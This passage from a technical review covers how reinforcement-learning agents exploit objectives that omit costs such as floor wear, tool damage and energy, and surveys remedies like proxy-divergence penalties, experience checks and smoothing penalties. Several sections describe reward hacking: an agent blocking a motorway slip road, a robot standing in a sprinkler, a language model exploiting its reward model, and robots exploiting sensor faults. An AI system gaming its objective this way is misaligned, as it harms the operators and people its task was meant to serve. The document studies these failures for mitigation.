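| €0 | €0 | €0 |
| €4 | €8 | €4 |
| €9 | €12 | €3 |
| €16 | €16 | €0 |
| €100 | €40 | −€60 |

A robot whose objective includes only the savings will go as far down the table as the floor allows. The result is still €3 a week better than no damage if the damage can't exceed €9 a week, but €60 worse if it can reach €100.

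The main theorem generalises this. For any level of utility, however low, full optimisation brings utility down to that level or below if the worst state of an unnamed attribute is bad enough. This is true whichever attributes the objective names and whatever algorithm the robot uses. The result holds if and only if, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. The floor example meets this condition because savings grow more slowly than damage. If every euro of damage saved €2, the condition would fail, and wearing out the floor would raise the total, although the floor's owner would still lose.

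Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. In their calculation, optimising for only two of these, whichever two they were, eventually reduced the designer's utility below its starting level.

The theorem's unlimited losses are an exaggeration for ordinary wear, because wearing out a floor can't cost much more than replacing it. The result is more worrying when wear leads to something worse, such as a rut that tips over a loaded forklift.

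Two remedies also follow from the model. The robot can hold every unnamed attribute constant, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that this is hard when these attributes are many and unknown. Or the person can change the objective at regular intervals, each time naming the attributes that give the most utility for the budget they use. In the floor example, the next euro of damage saves €2 when damage is €1, but only 67 cents when it is €9. The operator should therefore name the savings until damage reaches €4 a week, and then name the floor.

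The second remedy works only if the robot changes things slowly compared with the interval between checks, and if it damages an unnamed attribute only when it gains something by doing so. Without that last assumption, only switching the robot off at once guarantees no loss. With both remedies, the person can reach the best possible state. For a warehouse, this supports inspecting the floor regularly and adjusting the reward's weights, since a reward that was right at installation may not stay right.

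### Savings that cost nothing

One objection to the model is that it rules out efficiency gains by assuming that every improvement uses up some budget. Some changes bring gains without a trade-off. Slowing a hurried arm, for example, saves energy and reduces wear, and the floor still gets clean.

The objection is mistaken as it stands, because an agent can use budget without exhausting it, and the condition *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 includes states with budget to spare. A wasteful robot starts in such a state, and every attribute can improve until the robot reaches the Pareto front, where *C*(*s*) = 0. In the duration model, a hurried arm reaches the front at a duration of 1.86 seconds, and energy and wear conflict only beyond that point.

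This helps explain why crude objectives, such as a penalty on energy alone, often work well at first. But the theorem is about the end point of optimisation, and a wasteful start only delays reaching it. Also, nothing in the model makes the robot use its spare budget to protect the floor.

The assumption that *C* rises strictly with every attribute is harder to defend. It implies that a robot on the Pareto front can always gain a little on a named attribute by letting an unnamed one get worse, but real machines often run out of such trades. A robot penalised for energy alone settles on the 1.86-second move, because a faster one would use more energy. A faster move would also wear the bearings more, so bearing damage stays far below its maximum. Similarly, a robot that rolls over a floor has some reason to keep it passable, because ruts would slow its wheels.

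When an optimiser leaves out a cost, that cost ends up wherever minimising the others puts it, which need not be its worst value. The result is still likely to be somewhat wasteful, because a small change near the minimum of the included costs barely raises them but can usually reduce the omitted one by more. For example, slowing the arm slightly below its most energy-efficient speed uses almost no extra energy but spares the bearings a good deal of wear. Even a small, rough weight on wear would capture such savings.

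### When a good stand-in stops working

The objective may also include a stand-in for a cost. According to *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), designers choose a stand-in by imagining typical behaviour and picking a quantity that tracks the goal under that behaviour. In a simulation of a motorway, for example, a designer might use average speed as a stand-in for short journey times, because the two go together when people drive normally.

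To make this precise, Laidlaw and colleagues fix a reference policy π₀, such as normal human driving. Let *R* be the true reward and *R̃* the stand-in, with means *m* and *m̃* and standard deviations σ and σ̃ under the reference policy. The stand-in is *r*-correlated with the true reward if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-m}{\sigma}\right]=r>0$$

This is the ordinary correlation, taken over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the stand-in earns a lower true reward than the reference policy.

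The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues excludes stand-ins that were never any good, and it sets a clear threshold for failure. An earlier definition, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, was too strict to be useful, because a stand-in could pass only if it was a rescaled copy of the true reward. The threshold of Laidlaw and colleagues is lenient, though. A robot that wears out twice as many gearboxes as necessary is not reward hacking by this definition if the reference policy did even worse overall.

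In the motorway simulation, a program controls a few of the cars. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained it to maximise average speed, it learned to stop a car on the slip road and keep it there. Motorway traffic no longer had to let anyone in, so average speed went up, but the cars stuck behind the stopped car never arrived. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation in normal driving gave no information about it.

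### Staying near a reference policy

The remedy that Laidlaw and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty for departing from the reference policy. They measure the departure by

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_0}-1\right]$$

where μ is the share of its time that a policy spends in a given situation taking a given action. The objective becomes

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

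where *J* is the average reward, with later steps discounted. The weaker the correlation, the heavier the penalty. They prove that if a policy raises the stand-in by *g* standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

of its own standard deviations.

The crate example shows how this can protect a floor when the objective leaves out damage to it. Suppose the reference robot drags one crate in a hundred, and each drag saves 2 cents but does 10 cents of damage. Suppose also that the operator's profit per crate varies by about 5 cents for unrelated reasons. The correlation between profit and the true total is then 0.98, and λ is about 1 cent. A policy that drags every crate has a χ² of 99, so its penalty is nearly 10 cents per crate. That is far more than the 2 cents it saves, so the robot goes on dragging one crate in a hundred.

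The formula fails if the reference robot never drags anything. Floor damage is then always zero, so profit and the true total agree perfectly, *r* is 1 and λ is 0. The theorem doesn't cover a new policy that drags, because it applies only to policies that do nothing the reference policy never did. Any weight above zero would rule out dragging, since the divergence is infinite, but it would also rule out every other new motion, including a slower one that would have reduced wear.

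Designers who train chatbots already use a penalty of this kind, but it compares actions rather than the situations they lead to. Laidlaw and colleagues use a simulated diabetic patient to show why that can be too weak. The stand-in in their simulation prioritises the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost like the reference policy action by action, yet the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Wear builds up similarly, so a controller that loads a joint slightly more at every step could pass a test on its actions while considerably shortening the joint's life.

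They tested the remedy in five environments. Two are the motorway and the patient. In a simulated pandemic, the stand-in leaves out the political cost of restrictions. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the stand-in also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. In the last, a language model learns from a small reward model while a larger one serves as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with higher values better and the first two rows in thousands:

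| Environment | Reference policy | Stand-in alone | Stand-in with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Patient | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |

Training on the stand-in alone did worse than the reference policy everywhere, and 25 times worse on the motorway. With the penalty, every result beat the reference policy. The last entry is missing because enough training could exploit the larger reward model too.

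The remedy recovered about 85% of the possible improvement in the motorway and patient environments, but only 16% in the pandemic one. The pandemic environment most resembles a missing running cost, because its stand-in omits a term. One environment is weak evidence, but the result makes sense because staying near familiar behaviour limits the harm from an omitted cost without giving the policy any information about how to reduce that cost.

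The results also depend on the penalty's weight. On the motorway, a quarter of the best weight gave −54, almost as bad as no penalty. For the patient, five times the best weight gave −113, worse than the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the best weight, but finding that weight requires the true reward, which a designer would not normally have.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make this last criticism and extend the method. They train the policy against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the stand-in. This gives a guaranteed gain of

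$$r g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

which is tighter when the policy stays close to the reference. With *r* = 0.9, *g* = 1 and χ² = 1, it guarantees a gain of 0.90 standard deviations, while the earlier bound guarantees 0.63. With χ² = 9, both formulas allow a loss of about a third of a standard deviation.

They also found that policies trained by the original method still visited situations that the reference policy never reached. The network that estimates how unusual each situation is had received too little training, and training it longer reduced the problem significantly. In the pandemic and patient simulations, their own network flagged no such situations, but they acknowledge that it may have missed them.

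A second version of their method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and considers only rewards of that form. It did best when the features were complete. When the true reward included a feature that was absent from training, its performance declined, while the version without this assumption hardly suffered. The second version therefore suits a designer who is sure of having listed every running cost, but one who may have left out a cost such as wear on the floor is better off with the other version. Both versions still require a guess at *r*, and Liu, Sun and Zheng say no principled method exists for choosing it.

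### Moving wear to where it is free

The robot that drags crates to spare its own gearboxes shows the simplest way to exploit a missing cost. An optimiser can also shift costs between two things the operator pays for. For example, a cleaning robot might decide when to request a new filter using an objective that includes the cost of filters but not wear on the fan motor. A €6 filter costs 20 cents an hour if it is changed every 30 hours, and 10 cents if it is changed every 60. But a clogged filter makes the €90 motor run hot and last 400 hours instead of 1,000, which raises motor wear from 9 cents an hour to 22.5. The cost in the objective halves, while the real total rises from 29 cents an hour to 32.5.

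A software agent that pays for each call to a commercial model, but not for queries to a shared database, may replace one paid call with hundreds of free queries, making the database's other users wait longer.

Before training, a designer can look for missing costs by asking what the agent could use instead of each priced item. Pricing an item without pricing its substitutes is risky, and the risk grows with the price. The robot has little reason to keep a clogged filter when the charge for a new one is low, but more reason as the charge rises.

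### Doing nothing

If the penalties for doing a job exceed its value, the optimal policy is to leave it undone. That is correct when the penalties match the true costs. Idleness is an exploit only when the penalties overstate those costs, for instance through double counting, or when the objective omits the harm idleness causes, such as a late delivery.

Training can also get stuck on idleness when working would score far better. Take a robot with a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, ANYmal's tracking reward and an invented penalty of half its speed *v*:

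$$r(v)=e^{-4(1-v)^2}-0.5\,v$$

Standing still scores 0.018 and walking at the commanded speed scores 0.5, but every speed between zero and about 0.37 metres per second scores less than standing still. A policy that starts at a standstill and changes in small steps therefore loses reward at first, and it may never reach the speeds at which walking scores more than standing still. The penalty at the commanded speed is only half the tracking reward, so the designer would not have noticed the problem by comparing the two totals.

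One way round this is to start training with a small penalty and raise it once the robot can walk. If the robot stops walking as the penalty rises, the designer can see roughly how large a penalty is too large. Comparing the trained policy with a robot that does nothing also helps, because a low figure for energy or wear is no achievement if the idle robot matches it.

### Acting where the wear estimate fails

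Even an objective that weights wear correctly depends on an estimate of that wear. Suppose damage to a bearing grows with the cube of the load, but the sensor that measures the load can't register more than 100 newtons. A robot can push for 10 seconds at 100 newtons or for 5 seconds at 200, with the bearing turning at the same rate. The first option does 10 units of damage, and the estimate calculated from the sensor's readings is also 10. The second does 40, but the estimate is only 5. A robot trained to minimise the estimate will learn to push in short, hard bursts.

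Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built simulated robots with faults of this general kind. One, a four-legged "ant", receives a false bonus when it moves forward fast with high contact forces, as if a motion sensor had reached the end of its range. Another, a two-legged runner, receives one when it runs fast with its front end low, as if an optical sensor had failed. Robots that learned in the ordinary way exploited the faults.

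Their remedy checks experience before the robot learns from it. When a reward differs from what the robot's model predicted, the program trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies with the robot's current estimate of long-term reward and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. Across seven tasks, with ten runs each, robots with this check performed about as well as robots trained on the true reward. They also kept improving without needing to stay near a reference policy.

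The check requires some initial data free of exploits. For the simulated robots, random movements were enough because they were unlikely to trigger the faults. The check also adds a good deal of computation, and its guarantee depends on how accurately the robot estimates reward. If the estimate for either copy can be wrong by up to ε, the check can accept experience that makes the true result worse by up to 2ε.

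This method seems suited to running costs that are measured badly, but not to those missing from the objective. A robot that has learned that high loads cause wear would have reason to distrust a reading that suddenly shows no wear under a high load. But if the objective has never included damage to the floor, the robot's estimate of reward won't include it either, so experience that leads the robot to drag crates would pass the check.

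A simpler precaution is to treat any reading at the limit of a sensor's range as evidence of severe wear. The designer can also measure the worn parts from time to time and compare the results with the estimated wear. If the estimate was accurate before training and is too low afterwards, the policy has probably learned to cause wear that the estimate misses.

### Energy as a limit on everything

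Since nobody can list every cost, some people have proposed in online discussions that an objective should penalise energy use or entropy production as a general limit on an agent's impact. The idea has some appeal because every physical action uses energy, a meter can measure it, and the designer needn't know in advance what the agent might damage.

For most robots, penalising energy use is nearly the same as penalising entropy production. Almost all the electricity a robot uses ends up as heat in the room, and the entropy this produces is the energy divided by the temperature. At a steady room temperature, the two penalties therefore differ only in their weight.

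The usual reply is that small amounts of energy can have very large effects. Pressing a key takes about a thousandth of a joule and may delete a company's records, while boiling a litre of water takes over 300,000 joules and harms nobody. Any weight on energy high enough to rule out the keypress would also rule out boiling the water.

The energy a robot uses is a poor measure even of the scratches it leaves. Under Archard's law, the same force over the same distance can remove a million times as much material in severe wear as in mild wear, although the work done against friction may be similar. Grit under a wheel can therefore matter far more for scratching than how much electricity the robot uses.

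An energy penalty can also encourage damage. If a robot draws 100 watts and needs two extra seconds to go round a vase, the detour uses 200 joules. Knocking the vase over takes less than one joule, so the penalty favours going straight on.

It also matters whose energy use the penalty covers. If it covers only the robot's own, the robot can reduce the penalty by getting other machines to do the work. If it covers everyone's, the robot can reduce it by switching off the building's heating.

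A ceiling on energy is still of some use as one limit among several. A robot with only a few hundred joules to spend can't demolish a wall by force, and a program with a small electricity budget can't run for months. But a ceiling restricts effort, not its consequences. In 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed penalising the consequences directly, by comparing the likely state of the world with what it would have been without the agent.

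## Experiments on energy use and machine wear

The laws for motors suggest that commands that swing back and forth for no purpose waste energy, and experiments on a drone and a robot dog support this. The evidence on wear is much thinner. Papers on smooth control often give wear as a reason for the work without measuring it. The best measurements come from a study that broke plastic tools.

### Smoothing a drone's commands

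Policies trained with reinforcement learning often switch motors rapidly between extremes. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) found this even in a toy problem where the agent only had to bring a number to a target. The ideal command was the difference between the target and the current number, but the agents learned large, almost all-or-nothing corrections and kept oscillating around the target.

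Their remedy, CAPS (short for "conditioning for action policy smoothness"), leaves the reward alone. It subtracts two penalties from the quantity that training maximises:

$$J \;-\; \lambda_T\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert \;-\; \lambda_S\,\lVert \pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert$$

Here *J* is the usual measure of performance, π(*s*) is the policy's command in state *s*, and the two λs set the strength of the penalties. The first penalty (temporal) compares the commands at successive moments. The second (spatial) compares the present command with the one the policy would give in a randomly chosen nearby state. Sensor noise constantly shifts the measured state a little, so a policy that reacts strongly to small shifts makes the motors jitter.

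Mysore and colleagues measured smoothness by the frequency content of the motor commands:

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

The sum runs over the *n* frequencies that make up the signal. *M* is the strength of each component, *f* is its frequency and *f*ₛ is the sampling rate. A lower score means a smoother signal. A steady command adds nothing to the score, however strong, because its frequency is zero.

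They then flew a small four-rotor drone with five controllers. One was a conventional controller, tuned by a standard recipe. Another was the best policy from Neuroflight, an earlier project that had tried to obtain smooth flight through an elaborate reward. The other three used the temporal penalty, the spatial penalty or both, and their figures are averages over ten separately trained policies, with the spread between policies:

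| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Frequency score (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.4 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.3 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 ± 2.42 | 7.59 ± 2.24 | 1.10 ± 0.32 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 ± 6.85 | 4.59 ± 2.70 | 0.37 ± 0.22 |
| Both (CAPS) | 9.28 ± 2.31 | 4.86 ± 2.32 | 0.16 ± 0.02 |

Compared with Neuroflight, CAPS cut the current by 79% and raised the tracking error by 79%. Mysore and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy acceptable for real flight. However, the conventional controller achieved 82% of that saving and tracked slightly better than Neuroflight. Most of the saving therefore came from removing a severe fault that ordinary engineering also avoids. CAPS used 40% less current than the conventional controller, but its tracking error was 85% higher. Someone who wants long flights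 might accept that trade, but a racing pilot probably wouldn't.

The CAPS policies also learned from a much simpler reward than Neuroflight's, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. But in simulation, Mysore and colleagues compared policies trained on the same simple reward with and without CAPS. Both tracked about equally well, and CAPS greatly reduced both the oscillation and the strength of the motor commands.

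Smoothness and current don't rank the five controllers in the same order. The drone drew slightly less current with the temporal penalty alone than with the conventional controller, although the commands were nearly three times as rough. It drew slightly more with CAPS than with the spatial penalty alone, although CAPS had less than half the frequency score. Both differences in current are well within the spread between policies, so the reversals may be due to chance. But they suggest that once the worst oscillation is gone, a smoother signal doesn't reliably mean lower current. One likely reason is that current also depends on how hard the motors push on average, which the frequency score doesn't measure.

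In their conclusion, Mysore and colleagues say that CAPS significantly reduced the heating and wear of the motors, but they report no measurement of wear. The claim is plausible for heat damage, because motor insulation ages faster when hot. If the heat in the windings grows with the square of the current, reducing the current by a factor of 4.7 reduces the heat by a factor of roughly 22. The effect on the bearings is less certain, because their life depends on load and revolutions, which the average current doesn't determine.

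### Where smoothing gets in the way

In *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022) taught Atalante, an exoskeleton for people with disabilities, to keep its balance when someone pushes it. They identified two flaws in CAPS. It penalises the random variation a policy uses to explore, so training may miss the best solution. It also suppresses the bursts of acceleration a robot needs to recover from a hard push.

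Their version applies the penalties to the policy's average command, so they don't affect exploration, and its temporal penalty adds up the absolute changes in command. If the changes were squared, one jump of 10 units would be penalized ten times as much as ten steps of 1 unit. With absolute changes, the penalties are equal, so the robot can still make a sudden correction. On the real exoskeleton, this version removed the vibration while standing and kept the sharp movements after a push. Training took slightly longer but reached the same reward.

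Duburcq and colleagues also explain why they didn't simply put a smoothness term in the reward. An agent maximises its total reward over time, so it will ignore such a term whenever jerky movement makes a fall less likely. This is a drawback if the designer needs predictable motion around a patient, but it is the right behaviour if the designer only wants to limit running costs, because a fall costs far more than a little gear wear. A penalty applied directly to the policy gives firmer control over smoothness, but its weight is even harder to interpret as a price. Duburcq and colleagues set a hard limit on power by ending a training trial as soon as the motors' mechanical power reached 3 kilowatts, which kept the policy within what the hardware could deliver without overheating.

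Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to the spatial penalty because it pushes the policy towards similar commands in all nearby states, including states where a good policy has to react differently. A walking robot that tilts by two degrees may need a very different command from one that is upright. The temporal penalty restricts only how commands change along the path the robot takes. The drone results fit this argument, since the spatial penalty on its own produced by far the largest tracking error.

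Dropping the spatial penalty might seem to leave the robot at the mercy of sensor noise. Ahn and colleagues prove that the temporal penalty offers some protection by itself. Let μ(*s*) be the policy's average command in state *s*, and let *s′* be the state that follows. Let *u* and *v* be two states picked at random from those that lead to the same next state. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mu(u)-\mu(v)\rVert^2 \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mu(s)-\mu(s')\rVert^2$$

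The right-hand side is twice the temporal penalty in its squared form. The proof starts from the fact that two commands picked independently from the same set have an average squared difference of twice the set's variance. That variance is the average squared distance from the commands to their mean. No other point has a smaller average squared distance to them, including the command in the next state. Lowering the temporal penalty therefore forces the commands in such pairs of states closer together.

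The proof does not cover nearby states that lead to different places. In the simulations, though, policies with only a temporal penalty were about as insensitive to noise as several kinds of policy with a spatial penalty, except with one learning algorithm on a spacecraft-landing task. The drone results are another reason for caution, because the frequency score with the temporal penalty alone was 0.056 in simulation but 1.10 in real flight, about twenty times as high.

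Ahn and colleagues' method, CATS, uses only the temporal penalty and raises its weight steadily from zero during training. Across five simulated tasks and two learning algorithms, it lowered the frequency score by 63% on average, and the average task score was never lower than without smoothing. They chose its settings for these tasks but took the settings for most rival methods from an earlier study, so tuning may explain part of its lead over the rivals.

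The gradual increase seems to matter. These are the results for a simulated four-legged "ant" under one of the algorithms:

| Temporal penalty | Task score | Frequency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,656 | 2.286 |
| Half weight throughout | 3,129 | 0.532 |
| Full weight throughout | 2,572 | 0.290 |
| Rising from zero to full weight | 4,251 | 0.557 |

Each task score is uncertain by about 500 either way, so the fourth policy may not be better than the first, but it is clearly better than the other two. With the full penalty from the start, the ant probably never found the best ways of walking. This supports the earlier suggestion to raise a penalty only once the robot can walk.

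Ahn and colleagues also tested three policies on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm had to hold its gripper within 10 centimetres of a target for a second. All three policies had done this every time in simulation. On the real arm, the policy without smoothing shook so much that it succeeded on only 3 of 36 targets, compared with 18 for CAPS and 26 for CATS. In a second task, placing a cube, the policies succeeded 4, 6 and 5 times out of 10 respectively, too few trials to separate the methods. Smoothing can improve task performance when the arm would otherwise shake violently. Ahn and colleagues mention energy and wear as reasons to avoid oscillation, but they measured neither.

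### Work and gait in legged robots

*Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) comes closer to measuring what smoothing saves. It starts from L2C2, an earlier method of Kobayashi's that requires similar commands only within a small region around each recorded step. The size of the region depends on how far the state moved in that step. L2C2 had little effect in practice, which Kobayashi and Yamanaka attribute to three faults.

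The first fault is in how L2C2 measures distance. It compares the policy's behaviour in the recorded state with its behaviour in a nearby test state, and closer test states are supposed to count for more. But it judges closeness by whichever measurement differs most. If a robot has 50 measurements and each varies at random, the largest difference is on average 98% of the maximum, so nearly every test state gets almost the lowest weight. The second fault is that L2C2's measure of the difference in behaviour can't exceed 1. Where the behaviours differ most, bringing them a little closer hardly lowers the penalty, so training has almost no gradient to follow. Finally, L2C2 averages over all states, so it spends effort on states where the policy is already smooth and too little on the worst ones.

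Their new version corrects all three. It was smoother than the policy without smoothing in all six combinations of three simulated tasks and two algorithms, and it performed the task better in five. Stronger smoothing slowed the simulated ant, whose task was to move as fast as possible.

They then trained policies for a real Unitree Go2 robot dog. It followed six speed commands in turn (forwards, backwards, left, right and turning each way), each for 1.5 seconds. Over ten trials, the new method significantly reduced joint torque, joint speed and mechanical work, while the robot followed the commands about as accurately as without smoothing. Every policy received the same commands for the same durations, so slower walking is unlikely to explain the saving, which makes this a fairer test of smoothness than most comparisons between a smooth policy and a jerky one.

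The work figure is torque times speed, so it excludes motor heat and the power drawn by the electronics. Torque also fell, so the heat probably did too. The electronics draw the same power however smoothly the robot walks, so the percentage of energy saved at the battery must be smaller than the percentage saved in joint work and motor heat combined.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka did not measure wear, but their method lowered torque, which reduces the load on the gears. The body accelerated less vertically, which they take as a sign that the feet hit the ground less hard. That should reduce shocks to the legs, and perhaps to the floor. Smoother motion also made the robot more stable. When they doubled the sideways speed and removed the pauses between commands, the robot without smoothing fell over and the one with the new method stayed up. If falls do more damage than ordinary walking, preventing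 them could extend the robot's life more than lowering the torque.

A penalty on energy can also produce regular movement without a smoothness term. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), Zipeng Fu, Ashish Kumar, Jitendra Malik and Deepak Pathak trained a four-legged robot to move at a given speed while using little energy. They did not specify a gait, but the robot learned different gaits for different speeds. On flat ground these looked like the gaits of horses and sheep, while on rough ground its steps were irregular. The energy penalty still needs a suitable weight, as the crawling dog of Peri and colleagues showed.

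A gait that saves energy can still be hard on the machine. If all four feet leave the ground at once, every landing sends a shock through the legs, and fatigue depends heavily on peak loads. To find out whether an energy-saving gait also reduces wear, someone would have to measure or at least model the wear.

### Counting the runs until a tool breaks

Measuring wear can take a long time, because a good gearbox can last for thousands of hours. The experiments in *Prolonging Tool Life* avoid this problem by using 3D-printed plastic tools that break after hundreds or thousands of uses. A robot arm uses the tool either to push a 2-kilogram cylinder across a carpet to a target, or to press down a door handle and pull the door open by 30 degrees. The robot can use any part of the tool, and some parts are thinner than others.

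The life estimate comes from the stress simulation described earlier, which uses Basquin's law and Miner's rule. If one run of the task does damage *D* to the worst-affected part of the tool, where 1 means failure, the tool can survive

$$\eta = \frac{1}{D}-1$$

further runs. The robot's reward consists of the ordinary task reward and a life reward:

$$R_{\text{life}} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\eta-\eta_{\text{lower}}}{\eta_{\text{upper}}-\eta_{\text{lower}}} & \text{if the robot completes the task}\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

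The reward for tool life must depend on completing the task. Otherwise, the robot might learn to do nothing, because a tool that never touches anything does not wear out.

The simulation can calculate the damage only after a run ends, so the program spreads the life reward back over the earlier steps, reducing it by 5% for each step further back. In the 20-step pushing task, the first step receives a little over a third of it. Without this, the robot would struggle to learn that its initial choice of contact point determined the damage at the end.

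The two limits in the formula change during training because nobody knows in advance whether a given tool will survive a hundred runs or a million. The program records the last 500 tool lifespans, sets the limits near the 5th and 95th percentiles, and moves them gradually as the robot improves. In simulations, all four tools lasted longer with this adaptive version than with a fixed formula, 1 − 1/η. The fixed formula's weakness is that going from 1,000 runs to 2,000 halves the cost of tools but raises the reward only from 0.999 to 0.9995.

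The fixed formula is nonetheless closer to a price. If a tool costs *R*, each run uses up about *R*/η, which is the fixed formula's penalty multiplied by *R*. The formula may therefore have failed because its weight was far too small, which the comparison doesn't rule out. The adaptive reward values 100 extra runs equally whether the tool would have lasted 100 runs or 1,000, even though for a €20 tool the first improvement saves 10 cents a run and the second less than 0.2 cents. The reward's scale also shifts as the robot learns. It suits a designer who wants a tool to last as long as possible somewhere remote, but a designer who can buy replacements should go back to weighting wear by the replacement price once training works.

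In simulation, tools in the pushing task lasted 1.33 to 8.01 times as long, depending on their shape, when the robot was trained with the life reward instead of a reward for the task alone. The cylinder ended up about as close to the target with either reward. In the door task, the two tools tested lasted 4.61 and 6.49 times as long, and the robot always opened the door. The gain came mostly from choosing a better part of the tool. With one tool, the robot trained only on the task turned it and hooked the door handle with a weak section, while the robot trained with the life reward lined up a strong section with the handle and pressed straight down.

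The researchers then ran the policies on a real arm until the tools broke:

| Task and tool | Runs with life reward | Runs with task reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing, tool 1 | 1,682 | 844 |
| Pushing, tool 2 | over 900 | 281 |
| Door, tool 1 | over 1,900 | 611 |
| Door, tool 2 | 824 | 522 |

Where the table says "over", the researchers stopped before the tool broke. Each figure is an average of only three trials, but the differences between figures are large compared with the variation between trials, which was at most 88 runs either way. The researchers cut small notches into the tools to make them break sooner and more consistently, so the absolute numbers don't apply to ordinary tools, and the ratios might differ too.

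The simulation predicted the direction of the effect better than its size. For the door task, it predicted a larger gain for tool 2 than for tool 1, but the real gain was 1.6 times for tool 2 and more than 3 times for tool 1. The real cracks mostly appeared in the regions where the simulation had predicted the shortest life.

The study doesn't report energy use, but energy would probably have little effect on the choice. If tool 1 costs €20, the life reward lowers its cost in the pushing task from 2.4 to 1.2 cents a run. At €0.25 per kWh, that saving would buy about 170,000 joules, enough to run a 200-watt arm for 14 minutes. A gentler way to push could therefore use much more energy and still save money. Tools without notches would last longer, so the saving would be smaller, but the electricity for one push costs very little.

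The robot also uses each tool in one fixed way for the tool's whole life. Since the most damaged spot determines when a tool fails, a robot that alternated between two equally strong contact points could in principle make the tool last twice as long. The researchers suggest choosing between several policies according to the tool's condition, but the robot cannot yet estimate that condition while it works.

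### Minimising torque instead of damage

The same study tested torque as a stand-in for wear. The researchers trained another policy to do the pushing task with as little torque as possible at the end of the arm, where it holds the tool. The reward for low torque had the same adaptive scaling as the life reward, so the two rewards differed only in what they measured.

Minimising torque made three of the four tools last somewhat longer than the task reward alone did. It did poorly on tool 2, and on tool 4 it fell far short of the life reward. The stress maps show that this happened because the contact points with the lowest torque put the greatest stress on the tool when the robot pushed forwards with tool 2 or sideways with tool 4.

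For example, the bending stress in a rectangular bar is proportional to the bending load divided by the square of the thickness. Suppose the robot finds a contact point that halves the bending load but shifts it to a section half as thick. The stress doubles, and if fatigue damage grows with the fifth power of stress, the tool lasts only 1/32 as long. The same change would lower a torque penalty, so raising the penalty's weight would only make the robot more likely to choose the thinner section.

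Torque is a good guide to damage when the load always passes through the same section, because lower torque then means lower stress. It is unreliable when the robot can choose where the load goes, as the robot in this study could and most robots that grip, lean or push can. A designer who had tried the torque penalty only on tool 1 would have seen an improvement and might have concluded that penalizing torque was a safe substitute for penalizing damage.

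The researchers ran this comparison only in simulation and scored it with the same damage model that trained the life-reward policy, which gave that policy an advantage. When they broke real tools, they compared the life reward only with the task reward. The match between predicted and real cracks gives the damage model some support, but a breakage test with the torque policy would be stronger evidence. The result also concerns torque on a tool that the robot holds. Torque in a joint could still be a fair guide to wear in that joint's gears, where the load has a fixed path.

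Even with these limits, this is more direct evidence about wear than the smoothing experiments provide. Those experiments show that smoother commands can save energy, but not that they also reduce wear. Here the researchers compared a common stand-in for damage with an explicit estimate of it, and found that the stand-in's usefulness depended on the tool's shape.

### Robots that adapt to worn joints

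*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* covers robots that have already lost some strength. Each joint has a health value between 0 and 1 that multiplies every command it receives, so a joint at 0.5 applies half the commanded action. The robot can't observe these values, so a network estimates them by comparing the commands with the robot's movements over the last ten steps. The policy receives the estimates as an extra input.

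The experiments, all in simulation, compared this policy, which receives estimates of joint health, with an ordinary policy and with one trained on weakened joints but given no estimates. On flat ground, a Go2 robot dog with weakened joints scored 36.1 with the estimates, 18.2 with only the training and 12.4 with neither. For Cassie, a two-legged robot, the scores were 52.1, 16.9 and 14.9. A robot arm stacking cubes succeeded 27% of the time with the estimates and 11% or 12% without them. The estimates therefore helped far more than training on weakened joints alone.

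None of this slows the wear. The program picks the health values at random and usually keeps them fixed throughout a trial, so nothing the robot does can change them. A policy that strains the joints faces the same health values in the next trial as one that uses them gently.

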